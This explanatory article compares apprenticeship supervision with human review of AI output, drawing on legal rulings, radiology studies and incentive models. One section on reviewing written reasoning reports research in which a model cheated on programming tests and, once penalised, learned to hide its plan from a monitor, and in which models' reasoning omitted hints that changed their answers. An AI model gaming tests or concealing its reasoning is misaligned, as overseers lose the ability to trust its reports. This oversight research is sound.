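# Apprenticeship Supervision as a Model for Human Oversight of AI Output

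## What apprenticeship supervision is and why AI oversight is compared to it

Apprenticeship supervision is an arrangement in which a person who is still learning an occupation does real work in it, a qualified person checks that work, and the qualified person answers for the result. Craft workshops in medieval Europe ran on it, and hospitals, law firms and the building trades still do. The learner may be an apprentice electrician, a resident doctor or a junior lawyer. The word *trainee* covers all of them, as *supervisor* covers the qualified person on the other side. Judges, lawyers, software sellers and business writers now describe the checking of AI output in the same terms, with the AI system in the trainee's place. (They do not mean "apprenticeship learning", a machine-learning term for methods by which a program picks up a task from an expert's demonstrations.)

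### The parts of the arrangement

Outsiders use a trainee's work, unlike a student's, so a bad weld or wrong prescription can harm them. A qualified person therefore checks the work and answers to customers or patients who complain about it. Checking takes a lot of the supervisor's time, but it decreases as the trainee shows skill. Eventually the trainee qualifies, works alone and starts to supervise others, which is how the occupation replaces its supervisors. These parts of the arrangement depend on one another. A supervisor can reasonably take responsibility for somebody else's work only if the checking catches most errors, and can spend the time on checking partly because less will be needed later.

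A craft guild was an association of the masters of a trade, with legal backing from the town or ruler. Its masters took apprentices under a written contract called an indenture. One London indenture, reproduced in part by The Collation (2018), a blog of the Folger Shakespeare Library, required the master to "teach and instruct" the apprentice and to provide food, clothes and lodging. The apprentice promised to keep the master's secrets and not to be absent from service. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham described the master as both the apprentice's tutor in the art and his master "as to the profit which he derives from him".

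Apprentices began, so far as records show, with deliveries, cleaning and guarding the shop. Masters let them near valued customers and expensive materials only later, according to Mokyr (2018) in *The Economics of Apprenticeship*. Teaching took the master's time and spoiled materials, and he often made up for these losses with the cheap skilled labour of the final years, so he had a financial reason to train the apprentice to work with less help. The apprenticeship ended with a formal approval that let the apprentice practise the trade. In London, completing an apprenticeship to a freeman of the City was also a way to become a freeman, according to the archive catalogue AIM25.

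Nobody prescribed what apprentices should be taught. Epstein (1998) points out in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds could judge an apprentice's proficiency only afterwards. Guild inspectors likewise could judge only the finished product. Historians disagree about how far guilds protected quality. Epstein considers training their main purpose and quality control a secondary benefit, whereas Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, finds that they punished their members' bad work too mildly to deter it.

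Some guilds also admitted most of their masters without a proper apprenticeship. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had completed one, and fewer than one in ten in the Rouen ribbon-makers' guild. The rest, by Ogilvie's account, were masters' sons who had skipped the training or entrants who had paid for a privilege. In guilds like these, the title of master was poor evidence that anyone had examined the holder's work. Ogilvie notes in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* that between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out.

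Modern forms of apprenticeship depend less on the goodwill of a single master. In a registered apprenticeship in the United States, employer and apprentice sign a written agreement, experienced workers supervise on the job, and pay rises in steps as skill does. The programme must set a ratio of apprentices to qualified workers so that supervision stays possible. Medical residents have finished medical school and treat patients under a senior doctor, with formally defined levels of supervision. Epstein groups lawyers and doctors with machine-tool makers because their schooling leaves out the unwritten part of the job, which they have to learn through craft-like training.

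The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) sets the rules for trainee lawyers in England and Wales. It holds supervising solicitors "accountable for the work carried out through them", and under its *Effective supervision* guidance, a firm should check a larger share of a trainee's work than of work by someone who has long done it well. A supervisor with a general qualification may still not be fit to check a particular piece of work. Solicitors Journal reports that a managing partner admitted she had limited knowledge of conveyancing, the law of transferring property, and had relied on a colleague's experience and trustworthiness. The disciplinary tribunal decided that she was responsible for knowing enough to identify problems in the colleague's work.

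### Four things called responsibility

People say that the supervisor is "responsible" for the trainee's work, and the word can mean at least four different things. Suppose a trainee at a law firm drafts a lease for a client who is opening a bakery. The client wants the right to leave after three years with six months' notice. The trainee copies the clause from an old lease without changing its twelve-month notice period. The supervising solicitor, short of time, reads only the first few pages and signs the lease off, formally adopting it as fit for use. When the client later gives six months' notice, the landlord rejects it, and she has to keep paying for a shop she no longer wants.

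The trainee was responsible in the plain sense of having done the task and got it wrong. But the client will ask the supervising solicitor how the clause got through, and the solicitor has to tell her. This duty to explain and justify a result to the people it affects is *answerability*. Professional discipline is a separate matter between the solicitor and the regulator, and it concerns the solicitor's conduct more than the client's loss. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm, will probably fall on the firm and its insurer when it comes to the rent. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence even when the employer has done nothing wrong.

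If the solicitor had read the whole lease with ordinary care and still missed the number, the regulator might well have taken no action, but the solicitor would have owed the client the same explanation and the firm might still have had to pay. A solicitor can also be disciplined when nobody has proved a loss. Mondaq's *The importance of effective supervision* describes a solicitor who agreed to a fine of £12,500 for several breaches, including a failure to supervise a poorly trained trainee. The trainee had missed the warning signs of property fraud in two transactions, though it remained unknown whether either was fraudulent.

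Contracts can also move liability onto someone who did none of the work. In a thirteenth-century agreement from Arras that Mokyr quotes, Ouede Ferconne apprenticed her son Michael to a weaver for four years and pledged herself and all her goods to cover any loss or damage the master suffered because of him.

### Human oversight and the AI "intern"

The closest equivalent in AI to a supervisor's checking is human oversight, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when somebody uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less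 likely and less severe. To intervene, people must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Their medical example shows how different oversight can be from a master watching an apprentice. An AI tool scans images of the head for bleeding. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on a particular patient, a system designer watches for a decline in performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. Gaube and colleagues count all of this as oversight, and argue that it often has to be spread over several people to work. Apprenticeship tends to make a named supervisor responsible for checking the work and answering for it. The definition also requires less than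 apprenticeship does. A hospital could meet it without anybody explaining an error to a patient, relaxing a check, or teaching a successor.

The comparison of AI to a trainee comes largely from people giving practical advice. In an interview reported in *Treat your AI tool like a junior lawyer* (Doraisamy, 2026), Fiona McLay of Thomson Reuters gave the advice in the title, meaning that lawyers should verify the tool's output against trusted sources and put time into improving it. Thomson Reuters sells a legal AI tool, which McLay recommended in the same interview, so it has some reason to favor a comparison that makes errors seem a normal part of a trainee's development. In *Making AI Work for You*, published in the District of Columbia bar's magazine, Dylus (2026) prefers "genius intern" and advises lawyers to start the tool on low-stakes tasks and review its output as they would an intern's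 work. IT Brief New Zealand carried similar advice for businesses, suggesting that they let a model do a bit more once it has met the required standard for 90 days, and pull it back if quality dips.

Dylus compares generative AI to a trainee because it can give different answers to the same question, so a user cannot rely on it as they would on a calculator. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, gave another reason in remarks that MIT Sloan published when OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was current. He argued that AI models work more like people than other software does because they are trained on human writing, and that the errors they will make should be compared with the errors people make. If that is right, testing the AI once before use is a poor safeguard, and somebody has to keep reading its work as it comes in, as supervisors of trainees already do.

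Judges have also used the comparison to hold lawyers responsible for errors in work they did not draft. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration decision by the Upper Tribunal, a law firm had filed a document citing authorities that the judge could not find. The solicitor in charge said that a part-time trainee had drafted it under his supervision, and he accepted that AI had generated the false citations (fluent but false output known as *hallucination*). The tribunal said it made no difference whether the errors were made by "a hapless trainee or by ChatGPT", because the qualified lawyer had to ensure that someone checked the document. It referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Any claim by the client for money would be a separate matter, and Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* considers what the decision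 may indicate about how courts will approach such claims.

The tribunal's equation has a limit, because the same judges went on to rank a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through as likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work. Both let down the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails "to aid the development of more junior lawyers". On this reasoning, a lawyer who copies a false case straight from ChatGPT belongs with those who failed to check their own work. It makes no difference to the client whether the error came from a trainee or a chatbot, but it matters to the profession because only the trainee was going to become a lawyer.

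Some lawyers reject the comparison. In the United States, Rule 5.3 of the model rules of professional conduct requires a lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to keep that person's conduct compatible with the lawyer's own duties. *Why AI lawyers need a new ethical code*, published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, questions whether anyone can supervise an algorithm in this sense, because AI "isn't a human subordinate, it's a tool". The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, since a lawyer who relies blindly on a tool still faces the consequences when it fails.

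The objection is stronger when it concerns who besides the supervisor can be held responsible. Suppose an AI system had drafted the bakery lease instead of the trainee. The system would have done the task, but every other kind of responsibility would rest with people and organisations. The supervising solicitor could still ask the system where the twelve months came from, and might get a plausible reply, but no regulator could discipline it and no client could sue it. There would, however, be a developer for the client to pursue, which there isn't with a human trainee.

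Confidentiality also weakens the comparison. One of the London apprentice's basic promises was to keep the master's secrets, and a law firm expects the same of an intern, who needs to see the client's file to be useful on most matters. Yet Dylus, who recommended the genius intern comparison, advises lawyers to treat AI systems as "adverse counterparties" when handling private information and never to give them privileged text. Dylus founded a company that makes redaction software, but the Upper Tribunal was just as firm that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality.

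People who call AI a junior or an intern usually borrow one or two parts of apprenticeship supervision. McLay borrows the checking of work, the advice in IT Brief New Zealand also borrows the loosening of supervision, and the tribunal wants a qualified person to answer for the result. With trainees, these parts work partly because the rest of the arrangement is in place. Whether apprenticeship supervision is a good model for overseeing AI depends on which of its parts can be applied to AI, and on how the others must change when one cannot.

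## How supervisors check trainees' work

People who compare AI to a trainee usually want somebody to check its output. Hospitals are a good example of checking trainees' work because they have written rules for it, and researchers have counted some of the errors it catches and misses.

### Levels of supervision

Residency programmes in the United States need accreditation from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME). Its current rules, *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), define three levels of supervision. Under *direct supervision*, the supervising doctor is "physically present with the resident during the key portions of the patient interaction" or, if the specialty allows it, follows the interaction through a live link. Under *indirect supervision*, the supervisor is not watching or listening but is "immediately available" to give guidance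 or start supervising directly. Under *oversight*, the supervisor reviews the case and gives feedback after the patient has received the care. The EU's AI Act uses the word more broadly, and its "human oversight" includes stepping in while a system is running.

First-year residents start with a supervisor physically present. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's training and ability and on how complicated and urgent the patient's condition is, so the same resident may work alone on one patient and under direct supervision on the next. At every level, the *attending* (the senior doctor in charge of the patient, called a consultant in Britain) remains "ultimately responsible" for the care. ACGME also requires programmes to set out when a resident must contact the supervisor, and to keep the two working together long enough for the supervisor to judge what the resident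 can do. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), a proposed revision, keeps the three definitions and would require each programme to write a policy naming the procedures that need direct supervision.

Staff shortages can push supervision towards the loosest level, whatever the trainee's ability. In South Tyrol in northern Italy, trainee general practitioners may manage their own lists of patients during a three-year programme. Each trainee has a tutor, but *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility* (Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues, 2026) describes the tutors' supervision as mostly retrospective or remote. The paper attributes the trainees' early responsibility to a shortage of doctors rather than to any theory of how doctors learn.

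### A radiology check, step by step

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department at two in the morning with a headache, and a doctor orders a CT scan of his head. The radiologist on duty is a resident, who sees no bleeding and says so in a provisional report. The emergency doctor cannot wait until morning for a second opinion, so she relies on the report and sends the man home with painkillers.

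At about nine, a consultant radiologist reviews the same images alongside the resident's report. She sees a thin line of blood that the resident did not report. She corrects the report and phones the emergency department, where a doctor calls the patient and tells him to come back. If he had been an inpatient, she would have called his ward. In a department that teaches well, the resident also hears about the miss.

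In ACGME's terms this is oversight, because the hospital uses the work before anyone senior has checked it, so its value depends on how quickly corrections arrive. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, followed such corrections for six months in two Toronto emergency departments. Emergency doctors logged 28 misreadings that they considered clinically significant. Half of the corrections took longer than 4.8 hours and the slowest took two days. By the time the emergency doctor heard, 19 of the 28 patients had already left, but the doctors reached all 19 by telephone. They thought that some patients had suffered more pain or a longer hospital stay because of the error, but that none had died or suffered lasting harm from it.

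How often the senior disagrees with the trainee depends heavily on what counts as a disagreement. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) compared 993 overnight CT and MRI reports from a Nottingham hospital in 2022 with the consultants' final versions. They found discrepancies in 14.5% of the scans. Most were minor, but 5.6% of the scans had one that could have changed the patient's treatment, including 1.8% with a missed critical finding. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, an analysis of 1,250 CT scans, reports a similar overall rate, 14%, and slightly more major discrepancies, 6%. Other hospitals have reported much lower figures. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of more than 45,000 residents' readings that found major discrepancies in under 1%. Their own study had 28 cases from 18,185 examinations, or about one in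 650, but two-thirds of those examinations were plain X-rays, and busy emergency doctors had to remember to log each error.

A discrepancy between trainee and supervisor is also not always the trainee's mistake, since qualified radiologists disagree with one another and the supervisor is sometimes wrong. One study that Friedman and colleagues cite found that residents' error rate out of hours was lower than the rate of disagreement between board-certified radiologists.

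The kind of error matters as much as the rate. Of the 56 more serious discrepancies in Nottingham, 45 were findings that the resident had not mentioned, and only 11 were findings that the resident had seen but misjudged. If a resident misses a bleed, the report reads like one on a healthy brain, so the consultant can catch the error only by looking at the images herself. The solicitor checking the bakery lease was in the same position, since nothing in the wording of the notice clause showed that the client had asked for something else.

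Dean and colleagues checked the records two years later and found no documented harm to any of the patients with discrepant reports. They suggest the morning review may be the reason, but they cannot show this without a comparison group.

Junior auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions in working papers. Before the firm signs its opinion, a senior auditor reviews these papers to check that the evidence supports the conclusions, repeating little of the work. American auditing standards require the papers to be clear enough for an experienced auditor from outside the job to understand what was done and why. Engineering rules go further by requiring a licensed engineer who seals a set of drawings to have been in "responsible charge" of them, which in most American states means having directly controlled the design while others worked on it. An engineer who looks over a stranger's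 finished drawings and stamps them can face discipline even if the drawings are sound.

The difference has a practical reason. A consultant radiologist has everything the resident had and can reread the scan in minutes. Finished drawings leave out much of what the designers assumed or rejected, so an engineer who arrives at the end would have to redo much of the design to check it properly. Much of the work people now give to AI, such as a long contract or a large piece of software, is more like the drawings than the scan.

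### How much closer supervision helps

Some of the evidence that lack of supervision causes harm comes from malpractice claims. For *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), specialist doctors reviewed closed claims from five American insurers. They found 240 cases in which a trainee had played an important part in a harmful error, and a third of those patients died. The reviewers judged that lack of supervision had contributed to 54% of the trainee cases, compared with 7% of the 649 cases without a trainee. In most of the cases that lacked supervision, the attending physician was the one who had failed to provide it.

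The gap between 54% and 7% is wide partly because qualified doctors mostly work without a supervisor, so poor supervision can seldom contribute to their errors. The reviewers also knew that the patient had come to harm, which makes it easy to conclude that a senior should have been there. *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* (Myers, Gartland and colleagues, 2019) found that inadequate supervision contributed to 24% of 581 claims closed between 2012 and 2016. About three-quarters of those cases concerned procedures such as surgery. The two research groups selected their claims differently, so the fall from 54% to 24% is weak evidence that supervision improved. Neither study can show how often poor supervision did no harm, since such cases never reach an insurer.

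Studies that compare more supervision with less have given mixed results. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) reviewed 17 of them, covering doctors, nurses and other health workers. Supervision improved how staff carried out care, such as whether they followed guidelines, in 12 of the 14 studies that measured it. It improved patients' health in three of the six studies that measured it, and patients' experience of their care in none of the three that did. Three of the 17 studies were randomised. The benefit seems clearest for risky physical procedures. An earlier systematic review associated direct supervision of surgery with about a one-third lower risk of death.

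The most direct test took place on the general medical wards of a large American teaching hospital. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, asked 22 attending physicians to supervise residents in two ways, in random order. In one arm, the attending joined the residents on their morning rounds of patients already admitted. In the other, the attending skipped those rounds and discussed the patients with the residents later in the day. The trial ran for nine months and included 1,259 patients.

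There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the attending present, compared with 107.6 without. This difference of about 15% could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.21), but the trial's margins of error were too wide to rule out a benefit that large. Attendings also saw newly admitted patients with the residents in both arms. The trial therefore tested adding supervision where there was already a good deal of it, and it provides little evidence about the effect of taking supervision away.

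The attending's presence did change how the junior doctors behaved. Interns, the most junior, spoke for 55 minutes on rounds when an attending joined, instead of 64. Only 58% of the more senior residents felt autonomous with an attending there, compared with 97% without. All of the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 80% when they stayed away. The attendings may have noticed something that the error count missed, but a supervisor's impression that closer supervision has improved the work is evidently not enough to show that it has.

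Some observational studies also suggest that trainees can do selected work alone without worse results. Oliver, Kunac and McFarlane (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, analysed about 1.3 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. Patients did about as well when a resident operated without an attending at the table as when an attending took part. Attendings presumably chose which operations to leave to which residents, so the finding partly reflects their judgment. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* reports no measurable harm when residents in Taiwan worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes before an attending became involved, but more patients returned to the emergency department when residents worked alone for longer than two hours.

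Supervisors can do harm by overseeing trainees too closely or too little. In *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018) reviewed 90 papers on how junior doctors learn from senior ones. Trainees whose supervisors give them almost no responsibility lose motivation and finish badly prepared to work alone. Trainees whose supervisors are hardly ever there take on more than they can safely handle and worry that nobody will notice their limits. Too much oversight can also make care less safe. According to *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment*, it can stop trainees from raising concerns on rounds, which removes one of the checks on the attending physician.

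An AI system has no motivation to lose, so a reviewer can check every line of its output without discouraging it. This is one of the few ways an AI system is easier to supervise than a person, though checking every line still takes the reviewer's time.

### What supervisors know besides the finished work

Good supervisors rarely judge a piece of work in isolation. *Effective Supervision in Clinical Practice Settings*, a literature review, defines supervision as including the ability "to anticipate a doctor's strengths and weaknesses in particular clinical situations". Supervisors also watch trainees work, ask questions about the work and respond when trainees ask for help. People overseeing an AI system can get some of this information in another form, but some of the substitutes are much less reliable than they look.

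Supervisors learn a trainee's weak points slowly. Wiese and colleagues found that supervisors first rely on a newcomer's stage of training and what colleagues report, and later on what they have seen for themselves. Stage of training can be a poor guide. Dean and colleagues found no significant link between seniority and the rate of discrepancies among residents in Nottingham, although the study included only eleven residents and the senior ones may have taken harder scans. The type of scan mattered more. Consultants disagreed with 21.6% of reports on the chest, abdomen and pelvis but only 5.4% of reports on blood vessels.

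This kind of knowledge carries over well to AI. An organisation can record how often its reviewers correct the system on each type of task, and have them spend more time on the types they correct most. It may even learn faster than it would about a person, because everybody using the same version of a model faces the same weaknesses and can pool what they find. But a resident's weaknesses don't normally change overnight, whereas a developer can replace a model that quickly, leaving the organisation with a record of a system that is no longer in use.

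Supervisors also tend to understand trainees' mistakes because they once made the same ones. If a junior lawyer handles a difficult point of law well, a supervisor can reasonably assume that the junior has not invented the cases. The false citations in the Upper Tribunal's immigration decision show why a reviewer cannot assume the same of AI, whose fluent writing is poor evidence that its sources exist.

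Watching the work in progress has a closer equivalent in AI oversight. Many AI systems now carry out tasks in a long series of steps, and the software around them can log every document opened, search run and file changed. Such a log is more complete than what an attending physician sees on a ward round, and it is a reliable record of actions as long as the surrounding software writes it, not the model. A reviewer can tell from the log if a system summarised a contract without opening the appendix, but not whether it took proper account of an appendix it did open.

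A reviewer may also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that was doing programming tasks and sometimes cheated on the tests. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the written reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the monitored model often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers then penalized such passages in training, the model learned under heavy training to leave the plan out and went on cheating. Developers who train a model to produce reassuring reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less informative.

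Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment still shows that reasoning can look complete and sensible to a reviewer while omitting what decided the answer. A worrying passage in the reasoning is a good reason to investigate further, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the answer needs no more checking.

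Questions lose more of their value when the work comes from a model. When a supervising solicitor asks a trainee where the twelve months came from, the trainee can remember copying the old lease. The solicitor can also learn from the trainee's hesitation, and a trainee who lies risks a career. A model's answer to the same question is newly generated text, which may have little to do with how the model produced the clause. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, traced the internal steps of a small Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

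Reviewers can still ask questions whose answers they can check, such as which page of the client's instructions gives the notice period. They can open that page and look, so the answer is useful whether or not it describes what the model did. Reviewers of AI output probably do better to ask for evidence than for explanations, which is roughly how a senior auditor reads working papers.

Requests for help may be the hardest of these cues to replace. Indirect supervision depends on them, because a supervisor down the corridor relies on the resident to call. In *Bridging the gap*, Kwan, Crampton and colleagues (2016) worked with twelve emergency doctors in Sydney to list what a first-year doctor must be able to do with patients with chest pain. The list includes recognising a critically ill patient and seeking help "with appropriate urgency". Supervisors in the studies that Wiese and colleagues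 reviewed trusted trainees who knew their own limits and became wary of those who seemed overconfident.

The usual substitute for a trainee's admission of doubt is a confidence score, or an instruction to the AI system to say when it is unsure. A score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% certain are right. Many models are not well calibrated, partly because of how developers test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most standard tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits doubt. An organisation can check calibration against its own corrected output, but it needs many corrections and has to start again when the model changes. A high score on a wrong answer may also lead the reviewer to look less closely, a form of automation bias.

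Even a well-calibrated system would flag only the errors that it had some sign of. Similarly, the Nottingham residents who overlooked a finding had no reason to ring a consultant about it, because they thought the scan was normal. As a safeguard, consultants reread almost every overnight scan the next morning, whether or not the resident had doubts. Anyone using AI can make a similar rule about which outputs a person must check against the source, regardless of the system's confidence.

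## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

A rule can make someone check certain AI outputs, but that person may still miss the errors. These errors are often rare and tend to look like good work, and on some tasks the output reflects more knowledge than the reviewer has. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy, and researchers have tested some remedies much more thoroughly than others.

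### Rare errors

People who search for something rare often overlook it when it appears. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in the laboratory in 2005 by asking people to search displays for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of the targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

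Even experts can miss what they rarely find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer present in only about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a trained eye. The clinic and the study session differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients.

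People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for AI output because some kinds of error are much rarer than others. A contract reviewer might find something wrong in one draft out of fifty, but a missing "not" in only one out of a thousand.

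Supervising trainees is easier in this respect. The Nottingham consultants fairly often found something important to correct when they reread the residents' scans, but a reviewer of a good AI system may go weeks without finding anything serious.

Psychologists disagree about why rarity has this effect. In the leading account, people who rarely see a target come to demand more evidence before they report one (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). They may also give up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a simpler explanation, that people's minds wander. They had 60 people search for a coloured letter and, after a quarter of the trials, asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for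 most of the effect.

Both accounts could be right under different conditions. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report a rare target only when the experimenters told them whether each answer was right. Dewis and colleagues gave no such feedback. If this explains the difference, an organisation that regularly tells reviewers that recent outputs were fine may be teaching them not to look for errors. Reviewers who get no feedback may miss errors mainly because they are bored.

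All of these experiments used images. Comparing a contract with a client's instructions is a different task, so the exact miss rates do not carry over to text. The general tendency probably does, because boredom and a learned expectation that nothing is wrong do not depend on looking at images.

### What it costs to keep a reviewer checking

Reviewers may also overlook rare errors because they have little reason to keep looking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) make this argument in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. In a simple version, an AI system is right with probability *a*. Checking an output takes the reviewer an amount *c* of time and effort, and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays *w* for each result that turns out to be correct.

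A reviewer who passes everything through gets paid whenever the AI is right, which is worth *aw* on average. A reviewer who checks also gets paid for the errors he catches and corrects, which is worth (*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*)*w*, but he has to bear the cost *c*. He gains from checking only if

*w* ≥ *c* / ((1 − *a*)*d*).

Suppose that a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors.

| Accuracy of the AI | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors caught by checking all 1,000 | Smallest payment per correct result that makes checking worthwhile |
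|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | $12.50 |
| 99% | 10 | 8 | $125 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.8 | $1,250 |

The payment rises so steeply because the employer pays for every correct result, and the AI would have produced nearly all of them without help. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* quotes Cachon as saying that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

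Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, then as the AI's error rate falls, pay has to grow at least as fast as one divided by that rate. Spot checks by the employer don't solve the problem, because an ordinary output picked at random is almost always right whether or not the reviewer read it. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus that depends on the accuracy of a whole batch, might be cheaper. The proven minimum for those grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of one over the error rate, but it still grows without limit.

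If a missed error does harm *H*, a check prevents (1 − *a*)*dH* of harm on average, so it is worth its cost to society when *H* is at least *c* / ((1 − *a*)*d*), the same expression as before. With an AI that is 99.9% accurate, a $1 check is worthwhile once a missed error does $1,250 of harm. A reviewer is therefore right to skip the check on an internal memo if an error in it would waste only $100 of somebody's time.

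Paying by results becomes a problem when errors are more serious. If a missed error does $10,000 of harm, each $1 check prevents $8 of harm on average, so it is worth making. But an employer who pays by results would have to offer $1,250 per output to get the check done. The employer would therefore do better to accept the errors, even though everyone affected would prefer that somebody checked.

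These numbers assume that pay cannot fall below zero. If the reviewer instead lost $1,250 for every wrong result, the employer could get the same effort for about $1 per output, but few employees could afford such a loss, and careful reviewers would also lose money for errors that even a proper check misses. The numbers also assume that *d* stays at 80% as errors become rarer, which the prevalence experiments make doubtful. If *d* dropped to 50% for an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the necessary payment would rise from $1,250 to $2,000. Reviewers may also misjudge how accurate the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such misjudgments help determine whether a better AI leads to better joint work at all.

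The simple model also leaves out every motive except money. Doctors and lawyers care about their patients, clients and reputations. A supervisor benefits even from reading a trainee's correct work, because it shows how far the trainee can be trusted and gives the two of them something to discuss. Knowledge at Wharton, summarizing Bastani and Cachon's research, advises managers that professional norms are not enough to sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That may be true, but it is a claim about people's character, which a calculation about pay can't establish.

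According to the same summary, employers in this position may rationally limit their use of advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The last option already had some experimental support. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, for whom he had objective test scores. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a perfect system, a good one or a weaker one, and knew which kind they had.

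Recruiters with the good system spent less time on the applications than those with the weaker one, followed its advice more readily and made less accurate assessments. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Dell'Acqua concluded that employers may sometimes need a worse AI to get the best joint performance from recruiter and AI.

The experiment is weak evidence for choosing a less accurate AI, because the effect was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time on their own, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. By themselves, the weaker system was right about 75% of the time and the better one about 85%. Recruiters with the better system therefore lost roughly ten percentage points by overruling it when it was right, and would have been more accurate if they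 had accepted all its recommendations. Collins also notes that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their systems, so it is unclear whether the stated accuracy or the more favorable wording made recruiters less careful. The experiment is still decent evidence that people put in less effort when they think the AI is good.

### Planted errors and pay for inspection

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some. Airports in many countries already do this with X-ray machines that sometimes add a fake gun or explosive to the image of a passenger's bag and notify the screener straight away if she has caught it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

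*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each appeared in about a tenth of the ordinary displays. In one experiment, students found 68.0% of the real targets when none were planted. They found 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a target and then showed the students where it was. False alarms did not increase. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not lead students to look at more of the display.

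However, when every planted target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. A lawyer whose firm tests her with invented citations might likewise become good at catching them and still miss a wrong notice period. The firm can reduce this problem by planting the kinds of error its reviewers have corrected, but it cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

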